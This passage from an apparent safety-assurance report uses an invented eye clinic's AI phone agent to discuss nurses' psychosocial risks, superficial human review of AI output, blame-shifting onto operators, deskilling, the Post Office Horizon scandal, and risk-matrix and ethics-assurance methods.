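In many places, employers already have to treat psychological health as a safety matter. The international standard ISO 45003, published in 2021, covers psychosocial risks, which arise from how work is organised, how people treat each other and the conditions they work in. It combines the likelihood and severity of these risks, as safety engineers do for physical ones. But it is only guidance, to be read alongside ISO 45001, the standard for managing health and safety at work.

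Australia's model regulations go further and require employers to manage psychosocial hazards. Safe Work Australia says these duties apply whether or not the risk comes from AI. Employers must also review their safeguards before a change that may bring new risks, such as a software update. Safe Work Australia also says designers must tell employers about the hazards they have identified. In Australia, the clinic would have to review its safeguards for nurses before the supplier changed how the agent sorts calls, and could ask what the supplier knew about the strain on staff elsewhere.

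New South Wales has added a law about "digital work systems", which it defines as algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. It was the first Australian state or territory to do so, according to McDonald (2026), in *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems*. The new section 21A covers systems that allocate work. As set out in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), employers must consider whether such a system creates any of four risks:

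- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable performance metrics
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The clinic's agent would probably count, since it decides which calls the nurses get. The list covers overload but not loneliness or moral distress, which would come under an employer's general duty to protect workers' health.

Most of this law is not yet in force. It received assent on 18 February 2026, but SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that only the provisions for developing guidelines have started. The guidelines concern union officials' power to demand help with inspecting a digital system. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says the other provisions can't begin until at least a month after the regulator has consulted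 the public and published these guidelines. No start date was apparent by late November 2026.

Critics doubt that the law is needed. In HR Leader's *The legal implications of the Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026), Celia Antonovsky of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety argues that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks whether a person or a machine assigns the task. Business groups object mainly to union access. Antonovsky is right that employers' general duty already covered these risks, but a specific duty makes them harder to overlook. Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin* says that under section 21A an inspector could ask a government agency whether it had assessed a system's effect on psychological health, introduced safeguards and checked that they worked.

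National rules may also become stricter. A review that Safe Work Australia released in October 2026 recommends applying the "hierarchy of controls" to psychosocial risks, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026). This means an employer first tries to remove a hazard or redesign the work, and relies on training or personal coping only for any remaining risk. The recommendation is not yet law, though some states already take this approach. For the clinic, it would mean changing the rota before offering the nurses a resilience course.

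### An assessment for the clinic's nurses

The clinic can measure strain with questionnaires that researchers have tested. The draft below is short enough for a small clinic, and its triggers are invented.

| What to measure | How | When | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of a shift | NASA-TLX, six ratings of workload | After two ordinary shifts a month | Average rises for three months in a row |
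| Burnout | Work-related questions from the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory, scored 0 to 100 | Twice before the agent starts, then after 3, 6 and 12 months | Average rises by 5 points |
| Pace and control | Questions from the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire | As for burnout | Pace rises and control falls |
| Isolation | Three-question UCLA Loneliness Scale | As for burnout | Average rises in two rounds |
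| Moral distress | Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals | As for burnout | Any situation that most nurses find seriously distressing |
| The work itself | Rota and call records | Every week | A nurse gets more than three worrying calls in a row, or misses two breaks |

The first baseline round should take place before the clinic announces that it is buying the agent. After the announcement, nurses who expect job cuts may already be anxious, and a baseline taken then would make the agent look harmless in later comparisons.

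Within two weeks of any trigger, the head of nursing should meet the nurses and change something about the work, such as returning some routine calls to them or limiting the number of summaries per shift. The clinic should not give the agent more patients until the next results are in. A nurse who needs help should get it confidentially and straight away, whatever the averages show.

Five points is a deliberately low threshold for burnout. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the agent, a nurse's change from baseline has a standard deviation of 12 points (also an invented figure). The average change for six nurses then has a standard deviation of 12 ÷ √6, or about 4.9 points. A trigger at 10 points would rarely give a false alarm, but it would catch a real rise of 10 points only half the time. A trigger at 5 points would catch that rise about 85% of the time and give a false alarm in about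 15% of rounds. A false alarm leads to a meeting and perhaps a needless change to the rota, which is much less harmful than missing a nurse's burnout.

Long absences would be a poor main trigger because they come too late. *How Can NSW Government Agencies Prepare For Increased SafeWork Investigations?* (Holding Redlich, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require employers to report work-related absences of 15 or more consecutive days, including those for psychological injury. The clinic could use the same threshold as a backstop. Compensation claims are even less reliable, because their number also depends on the rules about who can claim. *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses* (Cueto, 2026) reports that New South Wales has narrowed access to workers' compensation while strengthening enforcement on psychosocial hazards, so claims there could fall even if workers were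 no healthier.

Patients need a simpler check. During the pilot, the clinic could randomly assign patients to hear from either the agent or a nurse, then ask both groups to complete a six-question anxiety scale of the kind Sirgabsou and colleagues list for vehicle occupants. Before introducing the agent, the clinic should also start asking the receptionist how often callers are abusive.

### What the answers can hide

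Burnout may rise for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a popular colleague leaving, so the comparison group from the skill tests should complete the same questionnaires. If several clinics are buying the agent, they could start using it in a random order, as in the note-taking trial. Pooling their results would also help with small numbers, since the average for 30 nurses would vary by about 2.2 points instead of 4.9, as long as the clinics did not differ much in other ways.

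Self-reports are unavoidable because only the nurse knows how she feels. But a nurse in a bad mood may give low ratings to the agent, the rota and her own health, which can make them look connected when they aren't. Call records provide a separate check. The revised vehicle framework also suggests measuring heart rate and eye movements, but a nurse's pulse also rises when she climbs the stairs, and sensors would subject her to the kind of monitoring that Safe Work Australia lists as a source of fatigue.

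Nurses may also not answer honestly. One who fears for her job might say she is coping, while another might exaggerate her stress to keep the agent out. In a team of six, leaving names off the form does not make the answers anonymous, because a manager can easily guess which ones came from the only part-time nurse. An outside occupational health service should collect the forms, keep the individual scores to itself and report averages only when at least five nurses have replied. The clinic should promise in writing not to use the results to judge performance, and should share them with the nurses' representative and the managers at the same time. If fewer than five nurses reply, the clinic should ask the outside service to find out why.

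The people most harmed may leave their jobs before the next survey. Suppose six nurses have an average burnout score of 40, and two of them, who both scored 70, resign. The average for the remaining four is 25, so the clinic appears to have improved by 15 points although nobody feels better. The outside service should therefore compare each nurse only with her own earlier scores, report how many nurses have left, and offer each leaver a confidential interview about why she left.

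## Tracing harm to organisations and to society

An incident report describes an event on a particular day, usually involving a particular person, but harm to an organisation or to the public often builds up without any such event. When a worn-out nurse resigns, for example, the clinic also loses her skill in assessing eyes over the phone. The occupational health service notes that she has left, but the clinic has no form for recording the lost skill.

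Government Communications illustrates this with a fictional recruiter, Sarah, whose employer buys an AI tool to score job applications and makes the training optional. Sarah finds the scores plausible and changes none of them. She doesn't ask a colleague for a second assessment because she assumes her employer wouldn't supply a bad tool. Each decision is defensible, and perhaps nobody is harmed if only Sarah works this way. But if every recruiter does the same and the tool is biased, the organisation discriminates against a whole group of applicants, and an investigator will struggle to find the decision that caused it.

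The effects may also come long after the cause. A manager who cuts the nurses' phone hours in March may have changed jobs by the time the agent fails the following winter.

Nobody is responsible for tracking the combined harm, either. Preston and colleagues note that when responsibility for an AI system is unclear, people watch it less closely and miss hazards. At the clinic, the supplier counts software faults, the head of nursing counts vacancies, the complaints officer counts complaints and the hospital counts arrivals, but nobody puts the four together. Even Fearnley and colleagues, who would leave society-wide harm out of safety assurance, accept that somebody has to deal with it. The clinic or a regulator therefore needs to decide, before each kind of harm is obvious, what to count and who will count it.

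### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the driver doesn't absorb the full force. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed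 the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows more directly how assurance standards can shift blame onto operators. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. The certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot met that standard, so only the pilots were left to blame.

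The clinic could make the same mistake in its contract. If the supplier promises only that a summary will reach a nurse within a minute of each call, the agent meets its specification even when the summary omits the patient's pain. The record then shows that the software worked and that a nurse clicked "approve".

Elish also discusses the 2018 Uber crash that led to the safety driver's conviction. Uber's software had disabled the built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

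These cases show how blame can shift, but not how often it does, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. They concern public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots did make mistakes, but Elish objects that many accounts of the accidents paid too little attention to other factors.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

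Operators may also blame themselves. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which people working with AI took more than their share of the blame for failures but shared credit for successes with the team. A nurse may say "I should have noticed" before anyone has listened to the call, and a busy manager may accept that explanation and close the case.

A useful indicator is the share of investigations that end only in retraining, reminding or disciplining the operator. Someone must also judge, case by case, whether the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. Suppose 18 of 20 investigations end in retraining alone, but only five of the 20 nurses involved could have prevented the mistake. At least 13 nurses were then retrained for mistakes they could not have prevented. One clinic has too few cases for such a count, so a health regulator that receives reports from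 many clinics should do it.

### Review that continues only on paper

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by having a person check its output. Government Communications names three conditions for doing this well: enough time, relevant expertise, and the psychological safety or authority to challenge the machine. A nurse with thirty seconds per summary lacks the time, and one who has never made a routine call lacks the expertise. If the clinic reserves same-day appointments for patients the agent passes on, she also lacks the authority to challenge it. In each case, the clinic's records will still show that a nurse reviewed the call.

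In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to code review at a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges, or adopts, it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

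| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

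The 2.09-fold increase in the first row covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Across the company, the number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The percentages understate how much reviewing people did, because the number of changes grew to about 310 for every 100 before. If the percentages and the totals start from roughly the same months, people commented on about 39 of the original 100 changes and about 65 of the later 310, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

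The likelier cause is that reviewers had too much to read, which is a failure of the first condition, time. Deference to AI does not seem to explain this. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes, but AI-written changes were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments after adjustment for author, month and size.

It is less clear whether the software got worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues treat the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality. The share of changes undone is a weak measure here because somebody has to notice a fault before a developer undoes the change, and fewer people were reading the code. A fault that takes two years to cause trouble would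 also fall outside the study.

The company may equally have lost little of value. Even before the target, people approved half of all changes without comment, and an AI reviewer may catch faults that those people would have missed. The figures fit either explanation, so the company could test which is right by planting known faults in some changes, as the clinic does with wrong "no concern" marks, and counting how many get through.

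Open-source projects offer some evidence on the second condition, expertise. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of AI-assisted changes came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most AI-assisted changes were closed without explicit review, and those from people with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Newcomers are more likely to misunderstand the code, so their changes should get more scrutiny than those of core members.

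*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. An average review rate at the clinic could similarly hide one nurse who approves everything on Fridays.

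AI-written code may take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes get no review at all. A manager who samples only completed reviews would therefore see diligent staff and miss the changes nobody reviewed.

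None of these studies measured the third condition, authority. The clinic can measure it by recording what happens after a nurse disagrees with the agent, especially how often she gets the patient an appointment. The head of nursing could collect this along with the weekly number of "no concern" marks that nurses question. In the invented clinic, one "no concern" mark a week is wrong. If nurses caught half of these errors, the chance of twelve weeks without an objection would be about 1 in 4,000. Twelve weeks without an objection should therefore worry the clinic, although a manager might easily read it as good news.

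He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. The clinic could do the same. A rule that nurses read 100 high-risk summaries carefully is safer than a claim that they review all 320, if trying to cover all 320 means that none are read carefully.

### Staffing cuts based on expected savings

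Government Communications also describes Robert, an invented manager under pressure to save money. He assumes that a team with AI assistants needs fewer people, without understanding which tasks depend on experience or personal contacts. The staff who remain have to manage the AI as well as do the work it can't do, and they are afraid to tell him that it isn't working.

The clinic's manager could make Robert's mistake by forgetting the time nurses spend reading summaries. If a follow-up call takes a nurse ten minutes (another invented figure), the nurses need about 67 hours a week to make 400 calls without the agent. With it, they need about 13 hours to ring back 80 patients and nearly 11 to read 320 summaries, or 24 in total. A manager who counts only the calls will expect to save 53 hours a week, but the actual saving is 43.

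But even an accurate estimate leaves the clinic exposed, because the hours it saves are the ones it would need if the agent stopped working. If the clinic keeps exactly 24 hours of nurses' time and the agent fails for a week, the nurses can make 144 calls. The other 256 patients get no call, and on average they include six of the week's ten patients with a problem. If the manager kept only 13 hours, the nurses would miss an average of eight of the ten.

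Instead of keeping all 67 hours on its rota, the clinic could arrange for former nurses to come in at short notice and keep a list of patients to ring first, such as those with sight in only one eye. The important number is the share of the work that qualified people could do by hand within a day of a failure. With 24 of the 67 hours available, that share is 36%. The clinic manager could calculate it every month, and whoever pays for the operations, such as an insurer or a public health service, could make it a condition of the contract. Switching the agent off for one day each quarter would show whether the former nurses come in.

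Robert's case is a warning, but Government Communications does not say how many employers have acted like him. The software company that He and colleagues studied seems to have done the opposite. Its total output rose faster than its output per person, which implies that about 50% more people were proposing changes by the end. Even so, human review covered a smaller share of the work. A company that dismissed half its developers because of the doubling would have had far fewer people to review the same volume of code.

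### When everyone makes the same mistake

A patient who doubts one clinic's all-clear can ask another, but this protects her only if the two clinics make different mistakes. Suppose that each clinic misses 10% of infections, again an invented figure, and that 1,000 infected patients each go to two clinics. If the clinics' mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss 10% of the 100 infections that the first missed, so both clinics miss 10. If both defer to the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, both miss up to 100.

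If the second clinic repeats a share *s* of the first clinic's misses, 0.1 × *s* of all infections get past both clinics. When it repeats half of them, that is 5% of infections. Each clinic's own miss rate stays at 10% whatever *s* is, so neither would notice from its own records that its second opinions had become less useful.

Buying a different product may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so better models won't necessarily make more varied mistakes.

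The 60% describes only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not a value for *s*. It also comes from old models and from test questions rather than phone calls. It is still a good reason not to assume that two products are independent just because they have different names.

Sharing a tool also has advantages. A tool that missed 0.5% of infections would protect patients better than two independent clinics that each missed 10%, and its supplier could correct a fault everywhere at once. For patients who never ask for a second opinion, shared mistakes do not change the average chance of a missed infection. They matter most for patients the tool handles badly, such as those with an accent it misunderstands, because they will have the same problem at every clinic that uses it.

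A medicines and devices regulator could measure *s* by keeping a private collection of recorded calls with known outcomes and running every supplier's agent on it. At a miss rate of 10%, it would need about 1,000 calls from patients with infections to observe 100 misses. A single clinic would take years to collect that many calls, and suppliers have little reason to test themselves against their competitors. The regulator should also record which underlying model each product uses, because two suppliers may use the same one. If that model fails, all their customers will need to find extra nurses in the same week.

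### The route from novice to expert

The nursing profession can lose the skill of assessing an eye by phone even if no nurse forgets it, because too few beginners learn it. Beginners used to hear many normal recoveries on routine calls before they met an abnormal one, but the agent now makes those calls.

The loss is slow enough to escape notice. Suppose a country has 10,000 nurses who can assess an eye by phone, and each works for 25 years after learning to do it. About 400 retire each year, so 400 others must learn the skill to replace them. If only 200 do, the total falls by 2% in the first year and by 20% after ten years. If 400 a year learned the skill from then on, the decline would stop, but the total would stay 2,000 below where it started.

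No employer has much reason to prevent this. A clinic that pays for a trainee to make slow, supervised calls bears the whole cost, and the trainee may then take the skill to another clinic. As long as experienced nurses are easy to hire, the clinic saves money by leaving the training to others.

Employment figures for young people are an early sign of whether something like this is happening, but they are hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers in general. We would expect this pattern if employers use AI for the simple tasks they once gave to beginners.

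The rival explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn partly by overhearing colleagues and asking them quick questions, so employers whose staff are rarely in the same room may find beginners less useful and hire fewer. Young people's employment in these jobs would then fall even if AI had no effect. A good test would compare on-site jobs with remote jobs that are equally exposed to AI. If the gap for young workers appeared only in the remote jobs, remote work would be the better explanation, though both causes could contribute.

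The software company's results give employers no clear reason to stop hiring juniors. He and colleagues found that output rose by about 27% among developers without a senior title and 42% among senior ones, but the differences between ranks were not statistically significant. The change in review may matter more for training. He and colleagues point out that code review passes on knowledge as well as catching faults. A junior whose change is approved without comment learns only that it was acceptable, and human reviewers now comment on about one change in five, down from two in five.

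Counting junior jobs is therefore not enough, because juniors can have jobs and still learn little, as the programmers who got complete answers from AI did. A professional body for nurses could record how many people each year first pass a test of phone assessment without the agent, and compare that with how many qualified nurses retire. Clinics would only need to report names and dates, and the body would see a shortage years before any clinic had trouble hiring.

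### Small harms across many clinics

An agent that does little harm at each clinic can do a lot in total. Suppose the clinic's agent needlessly sends one patient a week to the emergency department. To the clinic, the agent seems sensibly cautious, and the hospital sees only one more worried patient with a healthy eye. If 200 clinics use the same agent, it causes about 10,400 needless visits a year. At half an hour of staff time per visit, that takes about 5,200 hours from other patients.

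Only the supplier already knows how often the agent gives this advice across all 200 clinics, but it doesn't know which visits were needless. The hospitals know which were needless, but not who sent the patients. A national health statistics office could combine this information if emergency departments asked every patient with an eye problem who had advised them to come. Some of those visits will have saved someone's sight, so the office should count these too, and the result might favour the agent.

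### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal shows how far such harm can go before an organisation admits it. It involved Horizon, which RTÉ describes in *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* as the computer accounting system the Post Office used in its branches. Horizon was not AI. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, recorded their business on it, and it calculated how much money each branch should have.

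Sometimes the calculation was wrong. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which developed Horizon, discovered before the system was introduced that it could show losses that were "illusory rather than real". It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was accurate, and prosecuted sub-postmasters for shortfalls in their accounts.

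The Post Office's treatment of them ranged from demands for small sums to wrongful imprisonment, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted. It also reports that the Inquiry found a real possibility that the scandal had led to 13 suicides, and that 59 people had contemplated suicide.

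Horizon fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone in that the people nearest the system took the blame for faults they could not control. It does not fit her suggestion that the Therac-25's operators escaped blame partly because the accidents came to light slowly, since Horizon's faults also came to light slowly and the sub-postmasters were still blamed. The outcomes probably differed because a radiation overdose left an injured patient as evidence, whereas a false shortfall looked like theft or carelessness by the person running the branch.

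Each shortfall could also look like a problem with one branch. Only someone who could compare many branches and also knew about the software's faults could see the pattern. But lack of information can't be the whole explanation, since the Inquiry found that people at both companies knew the system could be wrong. If the Post Office had collected a perfect indicator and kept it to itself, the outcome might have been the same. Figures like these should therefore also go to someone outside the organisation who has the power to publish them.

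Horizon also shows that an organisation can over-rely on a machine when its users don't. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, attributes the suffering to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. The damaging reliance was at head office, not among the sub-postmasters who disputed shortfalls, so a test of the users would not have found it. An assessor who tests only the clinic's nurses could likewise miss over-reliance by the manager who investigates complaints about them.

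Redress has taken many years. By 31 January 2026, victims had received about £1.44 billion in compensation, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Claims that needed a full assessment took 450 days on average. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could be delayed by up to five years without more staff.

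The Horizon case is limited as evidence about human-machine teams. Horizon gave no advice and held no conversations, and nobody asked sub-postmasters to supervise it, so the case can't show whether people stop checking an AI system or lose skills by using one. A single disaster also can't show how common such behaviour is. AI could make a dispute harder to settle, because a model may not repeat its mistake when tested, or easier, because the clinic can replay the call. The account of causes is also incomplete, because as of November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the volume on human impact and compensation, and was still giving people it intends to criticise a chance to respond.

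The clinic can still use the case to decide what to record. Sometimes a patient will say, "I told it about the pain," when the summary mentions no pain. The clinic should log every conflict between a person's account and the machine's record, noting whether anyone replayed the call and whom the clinic believed. A health ombudsman could collect these records from many clinics and listen to a sample of the calls. If clinics usually believed the summary without replaying the call, the ombudsman would have reason to act before knowing how many of those patients were right.

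## Judging the risks, arguing that they are acceptable, and monitoring them

The invented clinic now has a shortlist of hazards, a measure of how often nurses accept wrong marks, and baseline scores for skill and burnout. Someone still has to decide whether the agent should phone patients, on what conditions, and what would make the clinic switch it off.

### Rating likelihood and severity

Engineers usually start with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Each hazard's cell determines its level of risk. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) compares the matrices of the US military and NASA. The military's highest likelihood category is for events "likely to occur often in the life of an item". NASA defines likelihood in percentages, with "near certainty" above 80% and "not likely" below 20%.

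These scales work only if the assessor has decided what to count. The clinic's agent wrongly marks one patient a week "no concern". The chance that any one of the week's 320 "no concern" calls is wrong is about 0.3%, which is in NASA's lowest band, but the chance of at least one wrong mark in a year is practically 100%, which is in the highest. The clinic should choose one period, such as a year of normal use, before it rates anything. It also has to turn slow harms into something countable, because a nurse doesn't burn out on a particular date. It could count the nurses whose burnout score rises by 10 points or more in a year.

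A matrix also leaves out how many people are harmed. Suppose that in one year the work makes one nurse seriously ill with depression, and about 2,000 patients, or one in ten, find the agent's call mildly distressing. Many matrices would put the rare but severe illness and the frequent but minor distress in a middle band, as if they mattered equally. The distress might well stay in the same cell whether it affected 500 patients or 10,000.

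The clinic could instead try adding up the harm, giving each patient's distress one point and the nurse's illness *w* points. The illness then outweighs the patients' combined distress if *w* is above 2,000. Questionnaires can measure how upset the patients were and how ill the nurse is, but they can't measure *w*. Whoever picks the number decides how many bad afternoons are as bad as one person's depression, and the total doesn't show that anyone made this decision. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, call this the problem of incommensurability. Even with a good measure of each effect, there may be no common scale on which to rank them.

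Health economists do have a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies time by quality of life, but using it still requires judgement. If the nurse loses 30% of her quality of life for a year, she loses 0.3 QALYs. If each of the 2,000 patients loses 10% for one day, together they lose about 0.55, nearly twice as much. If their distress lasts only two hours, they lose less than 0.05, and the nurse's loss is more than six times as large. The ranking depends on a guess about how long patients stay upset, and on the assumption that many small losses add up to a large one.

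The clinic should therefore assess the two harms separately and set a limit for each. Often it can reduce both, for example by capping how many worrying calls a nurse takes in a row and giving every patient a phone number to ring. If both remedies need the same nurse's time, someone has to choose between them, and the assurance case should record who chose and why.

| Harm | People affected in a year | Severity for each person | Do they gain from the agent? | Do they have a say? |
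|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows up a problem | 29 patients | Up to loss of sight | Yes, a more convenient call | They can ask for a nurse |
| Burnout | 1 nurse | Months of illness | Perhaps, fewer routine calls | The clinic consults them |
| Distress after a call | 2,000 patients | An upset afternoon | Yes, a more convenient call | They can hang up |
| Longer waits for emergency care | Unknown | From discomfort to serious injury | No | No |

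The first figure assumes that nurses approve 55% of the 52 wrong marks a year, the same share that one nurse approved in the invented test with planted mistakes.

### Who accepts the risk

At the clinic, the medical director accepts the risk. She is also responsible for the budget, so she gains when nurses spend less time on the phone. The people who might get hurt are in a different position, as the last two columns of the table show.

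Kaas and colleagues made this difference central to their assurance case for Dora, the NHS phone assistant used most widely for follow-up after cataract surgery. Their main claim is that using Dora is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably object. A reasonable objector doesn't just seek their own advantage but looks for an arrangement that other people, who are doing the same, could also accept. This idea comes from the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and John Rawls. The argument follows a general template that Porter, Habli and colleagues (2024) propose in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* for showing that a particular system is ethically acceptable in a defined setting.

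The template has separate tables for benefits, for risks, and for limits on people's freedom to decide for themselves. The assessors then look for three unfair combinations:

- someone bears risk and gets no benefit
- someone bears risk, gets very little benefit and receives no compensation
- someone directly exposed to the risk has too little control over it

The clinic fails the first check. The agent sends patients with healthy eyes to hospital, so people with other emergencies wait longer, and those people gain nothing from the agent, however many hours it saves. The clinic could fix this by having the agent transfer patients with healthy eyes to a nurse first.

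The test of reasonable objection also offers a different way to compare the sick nurse with the 2,000 patients. Scanlon's approach is to compare the strongest complaint each person could make, and the nurse's is stronger than any single patient's. Small discomforts therefore cannot add up to outweigh her illness. Applied strictly, though, this approach would also put her illness ahead of the distress of two million patients, which fewer people would accept.

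Kaas and colleagues applied the template to Dora in four workshops and found no clearly unfair combination, provided that the limits on people's freedom were not excessive. But they also found that the existing safeguards dealt more thoroughly with risks to patients, hospitals and the developer than with risks to clinicians. Hospitals decide to use Dora, and individual clinicians generally can't refuse, but they might still be blamed for its mistakes, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. The suggested changes included clearer rules on responsibility, chances for clinicians to develop their skills, and letting patients choose a human caller. Hospitals and the developer could also reinvest some of their gains in staff.

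These results were interim. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, and patient representatives and a wider group of frontline clinicians were to join the workshops only later. Because these are the people most likely to object, their absence makes it easier to conclude that nobody could reasonably do so.

The evidence about Dora also shows why an assessor should check how uncertain a headline figure is and whom it covers. In a study that compared its recommendations with an ophthalmologist's, Dora caught 94% of the patients who needed attention, with a plausible range of 85% to 98%, so it could be missing between two and 15 in every 100 such patients. That figure covers only Dora, without the clinicians who act on its reports. In another study, 60% of the patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment. But 273 of the 1,015 patients did not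 answer or finish the call, so the share of all patients was 44%.

Assaad is more concerned with whether people trust a machine for good reasons. Regulators already demand more of riskier systems, and Assaad's policy brief suggests regulating trust the same way. Trust would become a standard of operation, like safety, that an organisation meets through procedures and limits on use. The brief recommends defining trust for each setting, listing what systems can and can't do there, teaching people those limits, and involving them in the design. The clinic might write that the agent can handle routine follow-up after cataract surgery but not calls about glaucoma.

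Each approach can miss what the other finds. A nurse who trusts the agent too much may have no objection to it, so a search for reasonable objections could overlook her over-reliance. Another nurse might trust the agent exactly as much as is warranted and still burn out, which an assessment of her trust could miss. Education is the weakest of Assaad's recommendations, because flawed advice still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial after they had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

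Assaad's brief also suggests using voluntary ratings to encourage good practice before the law requires it. ANCAP, an independent body in Australia and New Zealand, publishes such ratings for car crash safety, and manufacturers compete for good ones. A health charity could publish a similar rating for voice agents, based on how many of each agent's mistakes nurses catch.

### One hazard as a bow-tie

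The bow-tie diagram that Fearnley and colleagues use also shows the measures that should control a hazard. Preventive controls go between the causes on the left and the unwanted event in the middle, and limiting controls go between the event and its consequences on the right. In their example, the event is a chatbot producing abusive content. More testing with hostile prompts would help prevent it, and limits on how much people can use the chatbot would reduce the psychological harm. More detailed diagrams also include escalation factors, which are conditions that make a control fail.

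For the clinic, the event is that a patient with an early infection gets a "no concern" mark and nobody plans to check again. The left side of the bow-tie looks like this:

| Cause | Preventive control | What could make the control fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent turns "it hurts when I look at the light" into "some discomfort" | The agent transfers every call in which the patient mentions pain | The patient says "gritty" instead |
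| The nurse approves summaries in batches | The rota includes time for reading the riskiest summaries | A colleague is ill, and the time goes on ringing patients |
| The patient doesn't mention a symptom to a machine | The agent offers a nurse at the start of the call | The patient doesn't want to be a nuisance |

And the right side:

| Consequence | Limiting control | What could make the control fail |
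|---|---|---|
| The infection damages the patient's sight | Every patient gets a list of danger signs and a number that a nurse answers, including at weekends | The patient can't read the list |
| The patient feels abandoned | A nurse rings as soon as the clinic learns of the mistake | The hospital never tells the clinic |
| The clinic blames the nurse | The investigator replays the call and checks whether she had the time, information and authority to act | The clinic has deleted the recording |

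The diagram can make the controls look more independent than they are. Suppose nurses fail to read a risky summary 20% of the time and fail to answer the phone 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together 2% of the time. But a short-staffed Friday can cause both, so the figure could be as high as 10%. The clinic should look for any condition that appears more than once in the last column.

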